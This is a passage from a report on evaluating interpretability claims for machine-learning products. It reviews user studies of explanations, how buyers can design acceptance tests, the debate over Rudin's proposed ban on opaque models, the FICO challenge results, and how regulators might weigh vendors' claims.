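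Image explanations have a similar problem. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, each with 50 people, that tested two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two methods that produce heat maps, BagNet and GradCAM. BagNet builds its heat map into the model's computation, while GradCAM adds one afterwards to an ordinary network.

In one task, participants saw a model's prediction of a bird's species, along with its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to use the explanations. The last column covers photographs that the model classified correctly.

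| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct answer picked from four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

For every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet's explanations carried some information, because people believed its right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the gap was only three points. The explanations were least useful when the model was wrong and people most needed them. In those cases, people picked the correct answer 26% of the time with GradCAM and 32% with BagNet.

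The three models with built-in explanations did not consistently beat GradCAM, which scored best in the last column and worst in the one before it. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. For ProtoTree, participants judged only the last two steps of the decision, since the whole tree had overwhelmed people in a pilot. Kim and colleagues also had no group without explanations, because with the names hidden, its members would have had no basis for answering. Some participants may have tended to agree with whatever they saw.

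*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores that prototype networks use and asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. This is a fair criticism of HIVE as a test of the full explanation. But it also creates a difficulty for the vendor, because if users need a simplified display, the buyer has to test that display, which no longer shows the whole computation that made the model interpretable.

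The technical audits had already shown that prototype networks' similarity scores can depend on things people don't notice. HIVE found almost no correlation (0.06) between people's similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores. Participants still liked having explanations, and would give them up only for a model that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes.

### When professionals get wrong advice

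Tasks involving bird photographs and apartment prices differ greatly from the work of a clinic or a benefits office. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps in Los Angeles. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group worked without the chatbot, and the others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%.

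On the questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the control group got 38% right. Caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion got 73% right, and those who saw a wrong one got 18.5%. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%. Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those whose chatbot was always correct got only 65% of hard questions right.

The caseworkers could not judge how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, so a buyer would have learned almost nothing about its accuracy from a satisfaction survey. However, the experiment didn't compare suggestions with and without explanations, so it shows why a test needs to include wrong answers but not whether explanations help people spot them.

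In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

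The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors to correct the model's errors, but the gain probably didn't come from better detection of errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time without it. Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without. On the cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the explanations made no significant difference, although the results still favoured explanations after a statistical adjustment for the accuracy of the advice.

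Other results are more encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice more often when they saw explanations, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice. Ud Din and colleagues report a study in which showing similar examples raised clinicians' accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, 35 neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, but the further rise to 88.5% with a heat map was not significant.

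Positive results can also come from an easy test. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice. In a trial of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). The explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

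### Design the acceptance test

The FDA says developers may need to test usability but sets no pass mark, so a buyer has to write its own test. Suppose the health authority buying the knee X-ray model wants to know whether the ten displayed findings help radiologists catch wrong arthritis grades. It could use 100 past X-rays, 80 that the model grades correctly and 20 that it grades wrongly. A panel of specialists should settle the correct grades beforehand.

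Test participants should be people who will use the product, with the same mix of experience. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better. But expertise protects users only partially. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

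The 20 errors should be actual mistakes by the model, shown with the findings it displayed when it made them. If the tester typed in a wrong grade, she would also have to invent findings, which might make the error easier or harder to spot than real ones would. A model that is wrong 5% of the time makes about 20 errors in 400 X-rays, so the authority needs a pool of at least that size. It should tell participants that the model can be wrong, but not how often, and shuffle the cases separately for each person.

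Participants should have as much time per case as they would at work. Allowing more time wouldn't necessarily make the product look better. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study of pathologists in which a model entrenched their mistaken estimates by agreeing with them, and time pressure weakened this effect.

The authority should divide the radiologists at random into three groups. The first sees only the X-ray, the second also sees the model's grade, and the third sees the X-ray, the grade and the findings. Without the first group, the authority would blame the model for mistakes that radiologists would have made anyway. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists saw 120 wrong predictions and their final diagnosis matched 93 of them. But their unaided diagnosis had also been wrong in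 81 of those 93 cases, so only 12 had changed from right to wrong.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording each clinician's decision before and after they see the model's result. This method needs fewer participants and shows which clinicians changed their minds. But the apartment experiments suggest that committing to an answer before seeing the model's may make people better at correcting the model. The authority should therefore use this method only if the product will also require an initial grade in normal use.

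### Count the errors caught and the good advice rejected

The results below are invented and are averages per radiologist. For simplicity, radiologists who reject a wrong grade always replace it with the right one. A real report should separately count the cases where a radiologist replaced one wrong grade with another.

| | X-ray only | Grade shown | Grade and findings shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
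| Correct on the 20 X-rays the model got wrong (errors caught) | 13 | 8 | 12 |
| Correct on the 80 X-rays the model got right | 62 | 76 | 70 |
| Correct grades wrongly rejected | – | 4 | 10 |
| Total correct out of 100 | 75 | 84 | 82 |

Seeing the model's grade led radiologists to miss five errors that they would have avoided on their own, and the findings helped them catch four of those. But the findings also led them to reject six more correct grades, so their total number of correct answers fell from 84 to 82. A vendor could advertise a 50% improvement by reporting only errors caught, but a radiologist who rejected every grade would get a perfect score on that measure.

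The total of 82 should not decide the matter either, because the test contains far more errors than normal use would. Suppose the model grades 1,000 X-rays and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 50 errors and 950 correct grades. If radiologists behaved as they did in the test, seeing the findings would help them catch 30 errors instead of 20, but they would also reject about 119 correct grades instead of 48. Showing the findings would be worthwhile only if missing an error did more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct grade. Radiologists may also be less alert when errors are rare, so the authority should treat the figure of 30 as optimistic.

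The number of radiologists matters as much as the number of X-rays. If the number of errors caught varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of four, a difference of 4 errors between groups of 20 would have a 95% margin of about 2.6 either way. With five per group, the margin would be 5.8, so the apparent benefit could easily be due to chance. The median study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed had ten clinicians in total. At three minutes per X-ray, 60 radiologists would need 300 hours in total, and several buyers could share the cost of paying them.

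The authority should again set the pass mark in advance. It might require that radiologists who see the findings catch at least three more of the 20 errors and reject no more than two extra correct grades out of 80. The product in the table would fail because radiologists rejected six extra correct grades. The vendor could then change the display, for example by hiding the findings until a radiologist asks for them or by adding a warning on unusual X-rays, and repeat the test with new cases and new participants.

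If the product passes, the authority can test one more group to see whether the content of the explanation was responsible. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations of a model's insulin doses and showed them to clinicians without telling them. The authority could show some radiologists the product's grade for each X-ray with another patient's findings, using only past cases so that no one's treatment depends on the answers. If these radiologists caught as many errors as the group with the real findings, the display might be making people slow down and look again, which a reminder could do just as well.

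## Decide how much weight the claim deserves

A model can pass every test of its explanation and still be less accurate than an opaque competitor. The regulator or buyer then has to decide how much accuracy, if any, to give up for interpretability. Some researchers would make interpretability a condition of approval, while others would ignore it if a product has good enough test results. The evidence supports using interpretability to choose between well-tested products, but not as a substitute for testing.

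### Rudin's case for a ban

In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Rudin proposes banning opaque models from high-stakes decisions unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model for the task. The ban would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. She would allow exceptions for models that are always right and for results that people can easily check.

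If two models are equally accurate, the people affected gain nothing from the opaque one and lose a chance to spot its mistakes. According to Rudin's slides, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, staff enter 137 answers by hand to calculate a COMPAS score. If they get 1% of answers wrong, about 75% of defendants will have at least one error on their form. She gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who lost a chance of parole because of a miscalculated score. In her 2018 paper, she reports that the three-rule list from the first section was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list needs only three inputs, so the same error rate would affect about 3% of defendants.

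The exception is hard to apply because nobody can prove that an equally accurate interpretable model is impossible, and a company selling an opaque model has little reason to look hard for one. Rudin also considered a weaker rule that would be easier to enforce. It would require such a company to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The company could still pick a weak method for the comparison. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found no stable ranking of interpretable methods for yes-or-no predictions, so a regulator should ask for results from several.

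### What the FICO challenge showed

Rudin's best-known evidence comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the company behind the main American credit score. Entrants received about 10,000 applications for credit secured on people's homes, with 23 inputs each, and had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the organisers did not think an accurate interpretable model was possible, so they told entrants to build a black box and explain it.

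Her group built one anyway, a two-layer additive model described in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021). The model sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as length of credit history, calculates a risk from each group, and combines the ten risks in a weighted sum to produce the final result. A worse value on certain inputs, such as missed payments, can never lower the predicted risk.

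| Model | Accuracy with original inputs | Accuracy with yes-or-no inputs | AUC with yes-or-no inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |

With yes-or-no inputs, these models' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other, and each varied by about two points between test samples. Preparing the data made more difference than choosing the model. When Chen and colleagues turned each input into questions such as whether the average account was under 48 months old, the neural network gained 4.7 points. This supports Rudin's view that simple models do about as well as complex ones on carefully prepared data.

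The prizes are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), by researchers at IBM, reports that FICO showed data scientists each entry's explanations and asked them to predict the model's output. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the mark and their speed for 30%. IBM's entry had two rules, each with three conditions, and was correct about 72% of the time. It won first prize, but Rudin gives its AUC as 0.62, so it would be a poor choice for a lender that needs to rank applicants by risk.

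The data were also unusual because FICO had selected high-risk applicants, about half of whom defaulted. One of the 23 inputs, the "external risk estimate", was a summary of other risk markers, so part of the calculation happened outside the readable model. The same was true of the invented account stability index in the section on scoring models.

### Results outside lending

A much larger study in medicine supports Rudin. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to predict who had ever had a heart attack. They decided in advance that a difference in AUC of less than 0.005 would not matter. The Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model, had an AUC of 0.8430, and the best of nine other models, a neural network pretrained on tables,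 had 0.8440. The Explainable Boosting Machine took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the network took 19 minutes.

Again, the inputs mattered more than the type of model. Many published models for this task have an AUC of about 0.89, but they use answers that patients could give only after a diagnosis, such as whether they have heart disease. Removing two such inputs lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly ten times the largest gap between models. A buyer comparing a transparent product with an opaque one should therefore check that both vendors used the same inputs.

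Broader comparisons are less favourable to her. *TabArena* (2025) is a public benchmark that ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which models gain points by beating others on the same dataset. In 2025, the best version of the Explainable Boosting Machine had a rating of 1,292, and the leading opaque model had 1,569. By October 2026, according to *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new model for tabular data, the Explainable Boosting Machine was at 1,254 and the leader, Kumo-Tabular, was at 1,957. With that 703-point gap, the leader should beat the Explainable Boosting Machine on about 98% of datasets. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the set of competing models changed.

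An Elo rating ignores the size of a win, so the 0.001 difference in the heart attack study would count as a full win for the neural network. But the gaps on the benchmark were not all trivial. *TabAbax* also reports that the additive model fell short of the best result on each dataset by an average of 20.6%, compared with 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular.

Rudin's claim that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes on tabular data is therefore too broad today. She was thinking mainly of uncertain outcomes, such as whether someone will reoffend, and it may still hold for many of those. Her proposed ban is still reasonable because it applies task by task, but it would bar fewer opaque models than she expected.

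The evidence is weaker still for images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks. Her group later built a simpler version of Mirai, an opaque model that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. The new model, AsymMirai, looks for differences between a woman's two breasts. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 against 0.71 within five years. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the gap was larger for African American women and for patients aged 50 to 70. Rudin's rule would allow a hospital to use Mirai unless someone built a better interpretable model. The audits of prototype and concept models also found that some image models were less interpretable than their designs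 suggested, so matching an opaque model's accuracy would not be enough.

### Does anyone need to know how it works?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine already accepts well-tested treatments without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Liam McCoy and colleagues make a similar argument, as do Boris Babic and colleagues. On this view, a hospital should ask whether a model improves care in a good trial, and a regulator that insists on interpretability could deprive patients of a more accurate product.

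The comparison with drugs has a weakness, because an aspirin tablet contains the same chemical everywhere, while a model's results can depend on local patients and equipment. Mirai's C-index, a measure similar to AUC on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.76 to 0.81 in tests in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found a C-index of only 0.63 among 3,110 Mexican women. For images from one manufacturer's machines, it was 0.55, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

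This is a good argument for testing models locally, but not for requiring interpretability. A doctor who could read every step of Mirai would probably not have predicted its score in Mexico. London's position has a more serious problem, because it relies on evidence that many products lack. A 2024 review of 692 AI devices authorised by the FDA found that only 62 had documents describing a prospective study of the device after its release.

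Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, cite that review in arguing for a different approval test. They consider knowledge of a model's internals useful because it can reveal faults that ordinary testing misses, but they call it a fallacy to make that knowledge the deciding condition for approval. Hospitals rely on exams, supervised practice and records of results to decide whether a surgeon may operate, without needing a theory of her mind, and they can stop her if her results are bad.

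They would approve a particular use of a model, not the model in general, and would require six things:

- The organisation uses the model only for the approved purpose.
- Someone can check its outputs independently.
- Someone monitors its results after release.
- A named organisation is responsible for it.
- People affected can get reasons and appeal.
- There are rules, set in advance, for restricting or withdrawing it.

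Failing any one of these conditions would block approval, however well the model did on the others. Konrad and colleagues accept that the monitoring requirement alone would block most of the devices in the FDA review. They have not tested whether products that meet all six conditions cause less harm, and people could disagree about whether a product meets them. Still, the list covers several things that an interpretable structure does not provide.

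Transparency deserves more weight when mistakes are hard to discover. A hospital can eventually find out which patients developed cancer, but a parole board that keeps someone in prison never learns whether he would have reoffended. The board therefore cannot measure how often the model was wrong about people like him, and reading the model is one of the few ways to find a bad reason for refusing parole. Konrad and colleagues similarly concede that internal evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal.

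### Zest AI and the lenders

Companies with products to sell have joined the argument too. Zest AI sells lenders machine learning models and its own technology for explaining them. Its *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025) argues that choosing an interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy". Budzik wrote *Human-Interpretable Models Are A Myth (And Why That's Okay)* while he was the company's chief technology officer, and in it he calls the demand for interpretability "a chimera".

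Zest AI is right that a lender cannot produce reasons for a refusal from a formula alone, since even a points score needs a comparison with other applicants. But its claim about accuracy conflicts with the FICO results. Zest AI reports that lenders who switched to more accurate models often approved 40% more Black and Hispanic borrowers at the same risk of default. The 40% figure compares the new models with whatever the lenders used before, which may have been much worse than a modern additive model.

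Zest AI also says that its explanations are not approximations, because they use Shapley values, the method behind SHAP. But even an exact Shapley value can fail to show whether two factors add risk separately or only in combination. Suppose one model adds 5 risk points for high debt and 5 for a missed payment, while another adds 10 points only if an applicant has both. Compared with someone who has neither, an applicant with both gets the same explanation from each model, with 5 points attributed to debt and 5 to the missed payment. Yet paying off the debt would lower her risk score by 5 points under the first model and 10 under the second.

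Vendors of interpretable models also have a commercial interest. One of them, Stratyfy, said in an interview for Consumer Reports' *Transparency, Explainability, and Interpretability in AI/ML Credit Underwriting Models* that it had borrowed its definition of interpretability from Rudin. A lender should ask both kinds of vendor for results on its own past applicants.

### A hypothetical choice between two models

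Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have a disease. An opaque model detects 90% of the cases and misses 50, while a transparent model detects 88% and misses 60. Staff review the chosen model's results. The hospital will find as many cases with the transparent model only if staff catch at least 10 more missed cases than they would with the opaque one.

| Missed cases the opaque model's reviewers catch | Missed cases the transparent model's reviewers must catch |
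| --- | --- |
| 0 of 50 (0%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| 25 of 50 (50%) | 35 of 60 (58%) |

This is hard because the missed cases are among the patients the model has cleared. If the transparent model also flags 7% of the 9,500 healthy patients, it clears 8,895 people, and only about one in 148 of them has the disease. Checking them all at three minutes each would take about 445 hours. An explanation that staff read only when the model flags a patient cannot help them find these cases. A test with three groups of users, like the one for the knee X-ray model, could show whether the explanation makes up the difference.

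The hospital should also make sure the difference is real. Suppose it tests both models on the same 500 cases, and the opaque model finds 30 that the transparent one misses, while the transparent one finds 20 that the opaque one misses. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

The comparison also depends on false alarms, each of which might lead to a biopsy. If the opaque model flags 5% of healthy patients and the transparent model flags 7%, the opaque model causes 190 fewer false alarms. If those rates are reversed, the transparent model could be the better choice despite missing 10 more cases.

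Overall figures can also hide bias. In the heart attack study, the additive model with a single threshold detected 75% of past heart attacks in women and 89% in men. XGBoost, an opaque model, had almost the same gap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues then edited the additive model's curves and adjusted its scores for each sex, which reduced the gap from about 13 percentage points to one. Removing every part of the model that used sex left a gap of about four points, because other inputs carried some of the same information.

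This is an advantage for later repair, since the researchers could see and record exactly what they changed. But setting separate thresholds for women and men worked about as well, for both XGBoost and the additive model. Both repairs caused slightly more false alarms overall, so the hospital would have to measure performance again afterwards.

Appeals matter less in screening than in lending or welfare. A rejected borrower who can see that the model counted a missed payment can prove that she paid on time. The lender could disclose an opaque model's inputs too, but it would have to rerun the model to tell her whether the mistake changed the decision. Accuracy figures don't include the value of correcting such mistakes, so a lender should estimate it separately.

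### Three uses of the claim

A vendor can use the claim to seek an exemption from review, to avoid performance validation, or to offer buyers an extra feature. Evidence that is enough for one of these purposes may not be enough for another.

| Use of the claim | Accept | Accept with conditions | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground for exemption | The law offers the exemption, the product meets every other condition, and intended users can check its recommendations in the time they have | The law allows it, but the user test covered only some users or cases. Limit the product to those until the vendor tests the rest | The law offers no such exemption, users cannot check the basis in time, or an important input is opaque |
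| Substitute for performance validation | Never as a complete substitute | Independent tests of the same version on similar patients or applicants already exist. Allow a smaller local test | The vendor offers only the model's structure, its explanations or tests on a different population |
| Extra feature | The explanation is faithful, it helps the intended users, and the product's accuracy is within a margin set in advance | The explanation is faithful but nobody has tested it with users. Show it only to auditors and developers for now | The explanation fails its faithfulness test or makes users' decisions worse |

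An exemption is the riskiest of the three to grant by mistake, because it removes the review that might have found the vendor's other errors. If the transparent model in the example detected 75% of cases instead of 88%, it would miss 125 cases instead of 60, and the hospital might not find out for years. If the regulator refuses an exemption by mistake, the vendor pays for an unnecessary review and patients wait longer for a useful product. This matters for a simple score that doctors can check, but the mistake is usually easier to correct.

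The vendor and its customers should reconsider an exemption whenever the product's users, purpose, inputs or displayed information change, even if the model stays the same. For example, if a hospital moves a risk score from routine appointments to the emergency department, doctors may no longer have time to check it.

Nobody should accept interpretability in place of performance validation. Rebuilding a points score can reasonably replace a separate test of the arithmetic, but not a test of whether people with high scores have the disease. Skipping that test could leave a bad product in use for years, while requiring it unnecessarily usually adds a few weeks and the cost of checking past records.

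The hospital should revisit the performance decision after retraining, a new scanner, a different group of patients or a change of threshold. It should also revisit the decision if results are poor, and it needs to define "poor" in advance. If the example covers one year, there are about 125 cases per quarter. A model that truly detects 88% of cases would have a less than 1% chance of detecting under 80% in a given quarter. The hospital could therefore suspend the model and investigate if detection falls below 80%, provided it follows up enough cleared patients to know how many cases the model missed.

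The case for weighing interpretability is strongest when it is an extra feature. Before seeing the bids, the buyer should decide how much accuracy it would give up for transparency, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did with their margin of 0.005. If the transparent product is within the margin, the buyer can reasonably prefer it. Otherwise, the vendor should have to show that the explanation helps users enough to make up for the lost accuracy. Bidders with opaque models for tabular data should also report how several interpretable models perform on the same data, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require. This takes little computing time. On *TabArena*, the Explainable Boosting Machine took about five seconds per 1,000 records to train with default settings.

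If the buyer overvalues the feature, it may end up with 10 more missed cases per 10,000 patients and with staff who trust the product too much. If it undervalues the feature, it may lose an easier way to find faults and answer appeals. The buyer should reconsider its choice after any update that changes the explanations, even if accuracy stays the same. It should also repeat the comparison when the contract is up for renewal, because opaque models for tabular data have improved quickly since 2025, and a transparent product that was once within the margin may no longer be.
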